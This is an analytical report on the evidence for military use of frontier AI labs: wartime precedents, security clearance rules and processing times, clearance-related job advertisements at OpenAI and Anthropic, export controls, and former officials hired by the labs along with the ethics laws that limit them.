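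Tracking where physicists moved would have been a better way to detect the Los Alamos laboratory than looking for physicists in uniform, which would have missed it entirely. A Princeton team led by Robert Wilson, whose own project had just closed, joined as a group, and whole experimental groups came from Berkeley, Stanford and Purdue. Oppenheimer also wanted people with particular skills, and argued in a letter that nobody already on the project had the qualifications of three experimental physicists he named, including Bacher (Oppenheimer, 1942).

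Still, a watch list of prominent physicists would have been unreliable. By Seidel's count, Oppenheimer set out to recruit 33 physicists, and only 15 came. Someone following the other 18 would have found many in universities or on other war projects. The arrival of several complete teams at one remote site was a stronger sign than the movements of any one prominent physicist.

### A lieutenant general from General Motors

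William Knudsen is the closest wartime precedent for the technology executives of Detachment 201. He left the presidency of General Motors in 1940 to help Roosevelt organize defense production, and in 1941 he jointly headed the Office of Production Management. In January 1942 the Army commissioned him directly as a lieutenant general, a rank that career officers usually take decades to reach.

The military already had access to the car industry when Knudsen was commissioned, so an observer who took the commission as a sign of that access would have been correct but late. Chrysler had been building tanks at a government-owned plant near Detroit since 1941, and General Motors already had large military orders. In February 1942 the government stopped all civilian car production. Orders, new factories and that ban turned the industry over to war production, and the government could have used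 all three even if Knudsen had remained a civilian.

The timing of his commission had more to do with politics in Washington. Roosevelt had just replaced Knudsen's office with a new War Production Board and put Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, in charge of it. The commission gave Knudsen another job, directing production for the War Department, where he did useful work touring factories and clearing up delays. But General Motors' military orders were a better measure of how far the company was serving the military than its former president's rank of lieutenant general.

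### What carries over to AI labs

The wartime cases suggest giving more weight to what working scientists are doing, and where, than to the rank or fame of prominent people. They support this only loosely. All four come from one war, and people remember Flyorov's inference partly because there really was an American bomb. Few histories record the times when someone noticed a gap in the journals and no secret project explained it.

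The largest difference today is that frontier AI labs already sell their product. In 1943 the atomic bomb did not exist, so the government had to gather the people who could invent it. The Pentagon can put an existing model on its networks with the help of a few engineers while the researchers who built it continue their usual work. Someone who repeated Peierls's check today and found all of a lab's researchers in their normal places could therefore not rule out levels 1 to 3. The movement of researchers is mainly evidence about level 5, and about level 4 if changing a model for military users takes a sizable team.

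Silence is also much weaker evidence for AI labs, which keep secrets from one another whether or not they do military research. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. The concentration of researchers is weaker evidence for a similar reason. Hundreds of leading AI researchers work at the same few companies because those companies pay well and have the computing power, whereas it took a secret project to bring so many physicists to Los Alamos.

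Job changes are far easier to follow than they were in 1943, since many AI researchers announce them or list their employers on public profiles. But most such moves are between companies, for ordinary reasons, and the most revealing move might not appear, because a researcher who switches from a consumer product to a classified project at the same lab can leave an online profile unchanged. Peierls could trust his lists because students would have noticed if a professor failed to turn up, whereas few people outside a company would notice an out-of-date profile.

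The nearest equivalent to a lecture list is probably a record of regular public work, such as conference talks, papers and open-source contributions. If 30 specialists in one field at a lab stopped all of this work within a few months but stayed employed there, that would deserve more attention than a retired general joining the board. They could still be preparing a commercial product, so an analyst would need to know how often teams at the lab had done this before an ordinary launch.

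## Security clearances for lab staff: what the records show

Under US federal regulations (32 CFR Part 117), a contractor may seek security clearances only for work that needs them. A lab that has obtained clearances for its staff has therefore almost certainly had a government customer or partner for classified work, or been close to getting one. The clearances do not show whether that work is planning air strikes or checking that a chatbot won't help someone build a bomb.

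### How a lab and its staff get clearances

Under the federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a lab cannot apply for a facility clearance by itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified information, so a facility clearance does not prove that the lab won a contract. A lab whose model reaches the government through a larger contractor could get its clearance through that contractor.

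The government then examines the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this for Pentagon work. The lab must be an American company with a record of lawful conduct and a real need for the information. The senior manager accountable for the facility, the facility security officer, and the official who runs the lab's insider threat program must also hold clearances.

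Other executives, directors and major shareholders who could influence the company go on a list of key personnel. Under the rules in the eCFR, the government can require each of them to have a clearance or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. A lab can therefore do classified work that some of its directors are not allowed to see. A director may also have a clearance only because of the board seat, so it adds little evidence beyond the lab's facility clearance.

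The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. If a foreign investor could sway decisions about classified work, the lab has to limit that power before it can qualify for a clearance. The remedies range from a board resolution to an arrangement in which cleared American citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. If a foreign investor has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the lab, at least one cleared American may have to join the board as an outside director. That appointment is a condition of a clearance the lab was already seeking, though an observer could easily mistake it for a new tie to the military.

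The lab's employees can see classified information only after that. The company must determine that each employee's access is essential to a classified contract, and keep requests to a minimum. The rules forbid building up "a cache of cleared employees". The employee fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and a government adjudicator decides whether the person is eligible. Foreign citizens cannot get an ordinary clearance, but in rare cases the government gives them a limited authorization that excludes top secret and intelligence information.

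An employee who is granted a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement and sees only the classified information the job requires. Access to compartmented intelligence (SCI) and special access programs, which are more tightly restricted than other classified information, requires separate approval from the agencies that control them.

A company may not use its facility clearance in advertising, but it may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. This is one reason so much of the public evidence comes from job advertisements.

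### Waiting times and already cleared recruits

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, from April to June, contractors' employees waited an average of about eight months for a first top secret clearance. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reported these averages in days:

| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
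| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives shorter times, 60 days for top secret cases and 40 for secret ones, because its figures cover only the investigation and only the fastest 90% of cases. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the average time for a first top secret clearance rose between fiscal 2022 and 2025. Applicants to the intelligence agencies wait 9 to 12 months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

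These waits affect when outsiders can expect to see cleared staff. If OpenAI had started the top secret clearance process for an employee on February 28, 2026, when it published the terms of its classified agreement, the average case would have ended in late October. Temporary eligibility can shorten the wait, but hiring someone with a current clearance is usually quicker. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the Pentagon takes about two days to approve the transfer of an already vetted worker.

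A former officer may therefore be worth hiring for the clearance alone, regardless of contacts. A lab that needs cleared staff quickly would look for such people shortly before or after signing a classified contract. Hiring several people with current clearances within a few months is probably a better sign of imminent classified work than hiring as many retired officials with lapsed clearances.

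A single clearance is weak evidence of militarization. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in the government's continuous vetting, which runs automated checks for new problems. The Performance Accountability Council distinguishes eligible people who have access to classified information from those who don't, and the Pentagon's totals include people who have left their jobs but remain eligible. A clearance listed on a lab employee's online profile may therefore reflect a previous job more than work at the lab.

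### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* is one of the most detailed public documents on clearances at a lab. The specialist manages a "high-volume" queue of clearance checks, access requests, visits and briefings, and helps reduce the backlog. The paperwork includes, "when applicable", requests for access to SIPR, the Pentagon's network for secret information. The listed qualifications include experience with sensitive compartmented information (SCI) or special access programs, and the ability to pass a polygraph test if a customer requires one.

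This is strong evidence that OpenAI does classified work continuously, which its Pentagon agreement had already made fairly clear. It is much weaker evidence about how many people are involved, because one engineer who visits three military sites could add a dozen tasks to the queue. The mention of special access programs does not show that OpenAI works on one, since a company would want a specialist who could handle such a request if it came.

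Anthropic's job advertisements show that the same kind of security post can support either risk testing or defense contracts, so the job title alone doesn't reveal its purpose. An older advertisement, *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, connects the job with testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other national security risks alongside government agencies. Another, *Head of Public Sector Security*, was for someone to guide the company through the facility clearance process. A later advertisement describes a team that manages the company's facility clearances and its compliance across the defense industry and the intelligence agencies. The team's personnel security specialist adds people to classified contracts, removes them and upgrades their access.

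None of these documents gives the number of cleared employees. The same rules apply to Google, xAI and Meta, so each must have a facility clearance and cleared officials if its own staff see classified information through a contract. But a large company can confine most of its classified work and cleared staff to a subsidiary, which the government examines separately from its parent. Google, for example, sells to government through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, whose staff could support Gemini on classified networks while most of the researchers who build Gemini remain uncleared.

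Clearances can also outlast the relationship they were granted for. Anthropic filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* on March 9, 2026, days after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In paragraph 84, Anthropic states that the government had consistently provided the clearances its staff needed for classified work, and that those clearances "remain in place today". Anyone using clearances to measure military access would have seen no change, even though the Pentagon had decided to stop using the company's models.

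This has ordinary explanations. The Pentagon had told Anthropic to keep providing services for up to six months, which would have required cleared staff, and some of the clearances may have been for work with other agencies. A facility clearance also stays valid until the government ends it. Anthropic had a reason to mention the clearances, since it was arguing that officials had never treated it as a security risk. But the statement is probably true, because the government could easily have checked it.

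### Support, supervision and testing

A lab employee may need a clearance to help military users, to supervise what they do with a model, or to test the model for dangerous knowledge. Only the first reason is a direct sign of military use, because in that case the model is already on a classified network or soon will be.

In the best-known case of testing, the NNSA began checking Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. Axios reported that the pilot program had moved to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not publish the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. An Anthropic researcher would probably have needed a clearance to learn exactly which of Claude's answers were dangerous, because a full explanation could reveal how to build a weapon.

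The week before that report, Anthropic had begun a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data company with large defense contracts, to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies. By November 2024 Anthropic had reasons to clear staff both for testing and for supporting users, and outsiders could not have told the two groups apart by their clearances. The government uses the same investigative standard for top secret clearances and for the Energy Department's Q clearance, which covers nuclear weapons information, and agencies generally accept one another's clearance decisions. An employee cleared to discuss the nuclear tests could therefore move to military work sooner, without a new investigation, once an agency agreed that the employee needed the information.

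More labs are likely to need cleared testers. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* describes a June 2026 order for the NSA to develop classified tests of commercial models' cyber capabilities. The order invites developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. If many do, cleared researchers will become more common at labs with no military customers, and will be weaker evidence of military use. However, the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to use a model that does well in its tests.

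### Could cleared safety researchers restrain the military?

OpenAI says that having cleared staff "in the loop" gives additional assurance that the Pentagon will not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company promised cleared safety researchers in its description of its February agreement, but the contract language it quoted does not include that promise. OpenAI also did not define "in the loop", which could mean anything from reviewing suspicious requests every day to attending an occasional meeting.

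The government largely controls what these researchers could see, since an agency can decide they have no need to know about a military operation. OpenAI says it can run classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses, to check independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. If the Pentagon lets cleared researchers read the flagged requests, they might notice an attempt to track Americans in bulk. Other misuse would be harder to recognize. An officer who asks for a summary of traffic in a foreign town could be planning an evacuation or a strike.

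Researchers who found a violation could report it to colleagues with the right clearance and a need to know. At least one executive should be able to hear the details, because the senior manager accountable for the facility must stay fully informed about its classified operations. Researchers could not share those details with directors whom the board had excluded from classified information.

The nondisclosure agreement makes it harder to report a violation outside the company. Federal agencies run hotlines where contractors' employees can report security problems without fear of reprisal, but these may be little help with a lawful operation that breaks a company's own limits. Inspectors general and congressional committees can also receive classified complaints. A cleared researcher could not take such a complaint to the public, and so may be less free to discuss a violation than an outside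 critic who knows less about it.

To stop a use, researchers would generally have to persuade OpenAI to use its control over the safety filters or its right to end the contract. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable or materially change an AI system that personnel depend on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant temporary waivers. If the Pentagon applied the memorandum to OpenAI's filters, a researcher who discovered a misuse might need the government's permission to block it. It is unclear how the memorandum fits with the terms OpenAI described in February.

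The government also controls the researchers' access to classified information. If it suspends someone's clearance, the company must cut that person off immediately. The government has published standards for these decisions and may not suspend people simply for objecting. Still, researchers are in a weak position to supervise the government when they need its permission to do so.

Anthropic claims much less power for a supplier than OpenAI does. It states in its complaint that providing Claude does not put it in a position to intervene in government decisions. The company was answering the accusation that it might interfere with military operations, so it had a reason to play down its influence, just as OpenAI had a reason to emphasize its own. The complaint also describes Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built using feedback from national security agencies and that refuse fewer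 requests than the civilian versions. By its own account, Anthropic has therefore supplied a level 4 model, one built for military users or with restrictions lifted. Its cleared staff did not prevent this, and some may well have helped build Claude Gov.

Cleared researchers can at least withdraw their labor. The rules allow employees to give up access to classified information, though the company must report their reason to the government. Edward Condon similarly resigned from Los Alamos, and the project continued without him. A lab might take the threat of withdrawal more seriously if it struggled to replace its safety researchers. OpenAI's promise is good evidence that its models were going onto classified networks, but weak evidence that its staff can limit what happens there.

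### Vetting without a clearance

A lab can vet its employees thoroughly without any of them getting a clearance. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to help willing companies protect their most advanced AI from threats such as theft. That help may include "assisting with personnel vetting," sharing information about threats and improving the security of data centers.

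Labs have a practical reason to accept government vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a California employer who commissions certain background reports must describe the inquiry to the candidate and let the candidate request a copy. This is a serious problem if the report concerns suspected links to a foreign intelligence service. If the government ran the check, it could keep the sensitive information to itself and send the lab only a recommendation.

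The article recommends matching the checks to each employee's access. Most employees would need only basic screening. Anyone who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or disable its safeguards would face much closer scrutiny, based partly on the government's clearance standards. From outside, this could look very similar to a clearance program, with detailed questionnaires, questions about foreign contacts and continuous monitoring, but only a clearance program gives people permission to see classified information.

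In a letter on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction did not involve security clearances. It covered "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen there. Just Security notes that the government does not publish letters of this type, but News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that quotes it.

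Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order applied to its foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a second letter two weeks later exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations, but only for Mythos 5. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

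The order was meant to keep the models from foreign militaries rather than to give them to the American military. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the order relied partly on a rule against diverting technology to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using that rule to require a license for every foreigner in the world. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to its newest models because of their citizenship, not because the lab's research had become classified. The order restricted them however thoroughly the company had vetted them, while American colleagues kept their access even without a clearance.

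This could happen again. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether. Under such a ban, every lab's most sensitive teams would consist of American citizens, whether or not they did any military work.

### Clearances for ordinary researchers

The strongest clearance evidence would be a rule requiring the researchers who train a lab's general models to have clearances. A lab may request a clearance only for someone whose work on a classified contract requires one, so it could not impose this rule simply to protect itself from spies. The rule would therefore suggest that classified information had become part of the research. That would point toward level 4, or level 5 if the government was also choosing what the researchers worked on.

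Such a rule would also make it harder for a lab to keep and hire researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are American citizens, but a lab that required clearances would lose most of the non-citizens and wait months for many of the citizens to be cleared. A lab would be very unlikely to accept this just to look more attractive to the Pentagon.

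Researchers might still need clearances for an innocent reason, such as discussing the results of government tests. In the earlier worked example, this possibility reduced the probability of operational military use from 77% to 50%, so it matters whether the rule also covers people who don't work on testing. A few researchers might also get clearances by joining the reserve of outside AI experts that agencies must establish under NSPM-11, and their work there need not involve their employers' models. Such clearances would be much weaker evidence than a requirement set by the lab.

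Permission to store classified material where a lab trains its models would be another strong sign of militarization. The government decides on this separately from the facility clearance. A lab would need it to train a model on military secrets in its own buildings, but not if its engineers worked only at government sites. A facility clearance, a cleared director or a busy personnel security office shows only that a lab does some classified work, which could be testing.

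OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised clearance requirements mainly for work other than ordinary research. If either company began requiring clearances for ordinary research, its job advertisements would probably be among the first places the change appeared.

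## Former officials at the labs, and lab people in government

OpenAI began hiring former national security officials in February 2024, the month after it dropped its ban on military uses. *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (Burke, 2026) argues that the company recruited Washington insiders and then used their connections to win Pentagon contracts. The dates also fit a simpler account, in which OpenAI decided it wanted government customers and then hired people who knew how to deal with them.

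### The main appointments

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 people across the AI industry, not all of them from defense posts. The table shows the main appointments at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Person | Date | Former office | Post at the lab | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina Mulligan | February 2024 | Staff to senior Pentagon officials under Biden | OpenAI, head of national security partnerships | Selling |
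| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director of the NSA and commander of Cyber Command | OpenAI, director | Governing |
| Sasha Baker | August 2024 | Senior posts at the Pentagon and National Security Council under Biden | OpenAI, head of national security policy | Policy |
| Morgan Dwyer, Benjamin Schwartz | August 2024 | Commerce officials, with earlier national security posts | OpenAI, data centers | Infrastructure |
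| Tarun Chhabra | 2025 | Technology coordinator at the National Security Council under Biden | Anthropic, head of national security policy | Policy |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | National Security Council staff under George W. Bush | Anthropic, trustee | Choosing directors |
| Joseph Larson | July 2025 | Deputy chief digital and AI officer at the Pentagon | OpenAI, head of government | Selling |
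| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic, director | Governing |
| Dean Ball | Summer 2026 | White House adviser on AI | OpenAI, head of a policy team | Policy |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Government adviser on AI testing, a post he keeps | OpenAI Foundation, director | Governing |
| Dan Driscoll | November 2026 | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI, senior counselor | Advising |

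Mulligan and Larson have the jobs closest to military access, because both deal directly with military customers. Larson had previously been a deputy head of the CDAO, the Pentagon's main AI office. Burke relays reports that the Pentagon contacted him when its talks with Anthropic began to fail, and that he then directed the work on OpenAI's classified agreement of February 2026. These reports are probably the best published evidence that a former official's connections helped a lab win access. But the Pentagon would have had to call whoever ran OpenAI's government business, and it called because its talks with Anthropic were failing. Larson's contacts may have had more effect on how quickly OpenAI could sign than on whether the Pentagon wanted another supplier. OpenAI had also won its 2025 contract with the CDAO a month before he joined the company.

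The case for Mulligan's influence is more speculative. Seth Harp, a journalist who covers special operations, told Burke that Mulligan's former colleagues could help if OpenAI sought money from the secret budget for such operations. Nothing in the article shows that the company has done so.

A person's former office can also reveal little about why a lab hired them. Dwyer was once the top aide to the civilian in charge of military research, including AI, and Schwartz advised the defense secretary's office on terrorism and South Asia. Both joined OpenAI to work on data centers and other infrastructure after helping to carry out the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. That work explains their appointments much better than their time at the Pentagon. Dean Ball's government job, which included helping to draft President Trump's AI Action Plan, was not military. Dina (2026) reported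 in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that OpenAI had hired him to lead a new policy team before it sold shares to the public.

OpenAI says Driscoll will focus particularly on American allies, though his title, senior counselor for national security modernization, suggests work with the Pentagon. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) connects the appointment with Daybreak, the company's program to help allies and other partners defend against cyberattacks, which it has opened to Ukraine. Driscoll's experience would help with such work. Rogelberg notes that as Army secretary he traveled around Europe trying to broker an end to the war between Russia and Ukraine. His appointment may therefore be better evidence that OpenAI wants to sell to foreign governments than that the US military is getting more of its models.

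Anthropic's appointees sit on several bodies with different powers. Fontaine, who runs a defense think tank in Washington, is a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he helps choose the company's board but doesn't negotiate its contracts. In August 2025 the company also set up a national security advisory council, which has no authority over its models. The council's first members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary, and two former heads of the NNSA. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, also advises the company, though it is hard to see what he could give the Pentagon. Nearly all of these people were in place by the time the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

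The equivalents at other companies are mostly political figures or policy staff. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined Meta's board in April 2025 and became the company's president in January 2026. Microsoft, which supplies cloud computing to the Pentagon and to OpenAI, hired Lisa Monaco, Biden's deputy attorney general, to run its global affairs. Connie LaRossa, who had handled relations with Congress for the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, worked on Google's national security team and later moved to OpenAI. xAI's most important tie is its founder, Elon Musk, who led the government's cost-cutting drive in early 2025. His rocket company SpaceX, already a large military contractor, bought xAI in February 2026.

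### Paul Nakasone's seat on the OpenAI board

Paul Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board has drawn more attention than any other appointment at a lab. He led both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, from 2018 until early 2024. When OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment on June 13, it gave cybersecurity as the reason. The company wanted to protect its supercomputers, model weights and customers' data from increasingly sophisticated attacks, and it expected Nakasone to help it understand how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement did not mention military customers.

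Edward Snowden, who revealed the NSA's mass surveillance programs in 2013, rejected this explanation within a day. *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director* (Roytburg, 2024) quotes him telling people never to trust the company. Snowden wrote that there was only one reason to appoint an NSA director, and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth." This implies that a company with innocent intentions would never make such an appointment. That is too strong, because a company that fears theft by foreign spies has an obvious use for someone who spent years dealing with them. Snowden's fear was also about surveillance of the public, not military use of AI. Even if he were right, the NSA might gain access to users' conversations without any soldier gaining the use of a model.

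In Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military policy, reporter Stavroula Pabst argued that OpenAI was using safety concerns to push through an appointment that would normalize military AI. She pointed out that the company had recently dropped its ban on military use and that technology firms had won military and intelligence contracts worth up to $53 billion between 2019 and 2022. She thought OpenAI would probably become more militarized.

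The prediction was correct. OpenAI partnered with the weapons company Anduril later that year, won its Pentagon contract in 2025 and agreed to put its models on classified networks in 2026. But someone who knew only that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use could have made the same prediction five months before Nakasone joined. His appointment adds much to that evidence only if OpenAI would have been less likely to want a cybersecurity expert without military work.

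OpenAI had another reason to appoint a respected security official in June 2024. Several leaders of its safety work had recently quit, and it had just created a Safety and Security Committee, which Nakasone joined. Pabst herself saw the committee as an attempt to recover a reputation for safety. OpenAI might easily have thought that a general would help reassure the public, although Snowden's reaction suggests that it misjudged part of that audience.

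### What a director can decide

Nakasone has only one vote on OpenAI's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business that develops and sells OpenAI's models. The Foundation appoints the business's directors and can replace them at any time. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors. All of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of the business. Nakasone can therefore help choose or remove the people in charge and vote on major decisions, while executives such as Larson negotiate with customers.

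He has a more specific power through the safety committee, which at first could only recommend decisions to the board. Since the restructuring, it has been able to require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. The committee can therefore stop a model, but someone trying to increase military access would want OpenAI to supply one.

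A director could still help the military by choosing not to object. If the committee had doubts about a classified deployment, for example, Nakasone could argue that the Pentagon's precautions were good enough, and colleagues without military experience might defer to him. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract. The company also has not publicly defined the "safety and security" matters that the committee controls, so it is unclear whether they include the terms of a military contract. Minutes showing that the committee discussed the contract, and what Nakasone said, would be far better evidence than his biography.

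### The Cyber Command contract and the NSA exclusion

The clearest overlap between Nakasone's old job and OpenAI's business is a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found it in a federal procurement database, where it was described as "AI platform training". He reports that it was OpenAI's largest payout from the federal government. The company's better-known Pentagon contract was widely reported to be worth $200 million, but the government had committed only $2 million of that.

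The description leaves the level of access unclear. If OpenAI taught Cyber Command's staff to use ChatGPT, this was level 1, ordinary commercial use. If it trained a model on the command's own data, this was level 4, because OpenAI would have altered the model for a military user. The first reading fits the wording better, and the second would probably cost more. But Cyber Command attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so even lessons in using ChatGPT could help people who carry out military operations.

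Poulson says the contract drew little attention partly because rules exempt some military agreements from appearing on the government's main public spending website. Readers also had to log in to see the record. He also found two fake $1 awards to OpenAI in the procurement databases, which a security researcher had planted to expose a weakness. Poulson treats the Cyber Command contract as genuine, but ideally a second source would confirm an entry in such a database.

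Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to limit any conflict of interest from recruiting Nakasone before it won the contract. OpenAI did not reply, but companies often ignore such questions, so little can be inferred from its silence.

To show that Nakasone influenced the award, one would want to know when Cyber Command decided to buy, whether it considered other suppliers, and whether he spoke to anyone there about it. OpenAI's records might show whether he took part in the deal or recused himself. It would also help to know what similar commands bought, because a personal connection to one command would explain very little if several paid OpenAI for the same training. The case for influence would be strong if Cyber Command alone bought it, without competition and soon after a conversation with its former commander.

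The innocent explanation is that Cyber Command employs many technical people who would want to learn about the leading AI products, and OpenAI made the best-known one. A $3.5 million contract is also far too small to occupy the board of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's directors have links to customers outside the military, too. Not For Private Gain reports that two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in 2026 run companies that are significant customers. Critics reasonably worry about conflicts of interest, but few would conclude that those companies are gaining control of OpenAI's research.

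Influence could also be too subtle to leave a record. Cyber Command's officers may have been more comfortable buying from OpenAI because they trusted their old commander, even if he never contacted them. His appointment would then have helped the company even though he did nothing improper, and interviewing the buyers might be the only way to find out.

The Cyber Command contract also complicates what OpenAI has said about the NSA. Poulson points out that the contract was active on March 2, 2026, when OpenAI announced that the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. The two facts are compatible because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But the two organizations are very close in practice. They share a headquarters site in Maryland, and for most of Cyber Command's history one officer has led both, as Nakasone did. OpenAI's statement therefore did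 not rule out work with every organization Nakasone had led.

The exclusion still counts slightly against Snowden's view of the appointment. If OpenAI had appointed Nakasone to open its services to the NSA, it would probably not have announced, more than 20 months later, that the agency could not use them. But OpenAI made the announcement during a public dispute about surveillance, when it had good reason to reassure its customers, and a new agreement could reverse the exclusion. The NSA may also get level 2 access to OpenAI's models through the classified tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

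### What the law forbids former officials to do

American law generally lets former officials work for a company that sells to their old department. It mainly limits whom they may contact on the company's behalf, and for how long. The central statute is 18 U.S.C. 207, a criminal law that covers the whole executive branch.

Its longest restriction bars former officials for life from trying to influence the government, on someone else's behalf, over a specific contract, lawsuit or similar matter in which they personally played a substantial part. If the matter was only under their responsibility during their last year in office, the ban lasts two years. Neither rule covers general policy. The lifetime ban would stop Driscoll, for example, from arguing to the Army about a software contract he had negotiated himself, but not from continuing to recommend that the military buy commercial software.

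Senior officials, including generals and admirals, also face a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not contact their former department to seek official action for anyone else, even on a matter they never handled. The period is two years for Cabinet secretaries and a few others, but not for the Army secretary. Driscoll's year should therefore end in September 2027, and Nakasone's ended around early 2025.

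The statute largely permits behind-the-scenes advice. A former general can tell a lab's sales staff which office controls a budget, what its commander worries about and how to write the proposal, as long as someone else delivers it and the general does not reveal secrets. Such advice may account for much of a former official's value. But for a year after leaving, a senior official may not advise a foreign government with the aim of influencing a US agency's decision. During that year, Driscoll could not help an ally persuade the Pentagon to share an AI system, though he could help it use AI.

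Congress added stricter rules for the Pentagon. Under section 1045 of the defense authorization act for 2018, three- and four-star officers and civilians of similar rank may not lobby on Pentagon matters for two years after leaving, and one- and two-star officers may not do so for one. The ban also covers research and preparation meant to support a lobbying contact. But it applies only to contacts with political appointees, generals and other top officials, so once the ordinary cooling-off year is over, a retired general could call the colonel who runs a program. It also excludes some routine communication, such as answering an official's written request for information.

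Another law requires many senior Pentagon officials to ask for a written ethics opinion before they accept pay from a defense contractor within two years of leaving. These opinions state what the person may and may not do, but the Pentagon does not routinely publish them. Driscoll's ethics opinion would show more about how useful he can be to OpenAI than the company's press release does. Under a further rule, officials who played certain key roles in a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from that contractor for a year.

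Nakasone's two-year lobbying ban would have run until about early 2026. Poulson does not say when Cyber Command awarded its contract, but if it did so before the ban ended, Nakasone could not legally have lobbied its leaders for the contract, though others at OpenAI could have. Larson and Mulligan were less senior, so the law probably restricted them less, and for a shorter time. Observers looking for people who can win contracts should therefore pay more attention to former deputies and staff members than to famous generals who have just retired.

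These limits apply only to dealings with certain parts of the government. Constantin relays a report that Driscoll and Vice President JD Vance were law school classmates. The cooling-off rule covers Driscoll's old department but not the White House, so he could talk to Vance about AI policy that did not concern the Pentagon.

### From the labs into government

People also move from technology companies into government. They can bring knowledge of a company's models, but hiring these people does not give the government the right to use the models. For instance, a former researcher could tell the Pentagon that a lab's safety filters are easy to adjust, but the Pentagon would still need the lab's agreement to change them.

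Eric Schmidt's case shows that even a very prominent tie can do little to give the military access to a company's AI. In 2016, while he was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, he became chair of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. Two years later, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. It also banned the use of its AI for weapons, a policy it dropped in 2025. Schmidt was still on both Alphabet's board and the Defense Innovation Board when Google made the 2018 decisions. Anyone who took his Pentagon post as a sign of growing military access to Google's AI would have been wrong for years.

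Several people with technology backgrounds took senior posts in Trump's second administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. Michael Kratsios was the Pentagon's acting research chief in 2020, then worked at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI labs and also sells to the Pentagon. He now directs the White House science office. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is a former Uber executive. None of the three came directly from a frontier lab, and their appointments are better evidence of the industry's influence on policy than of military control over models.

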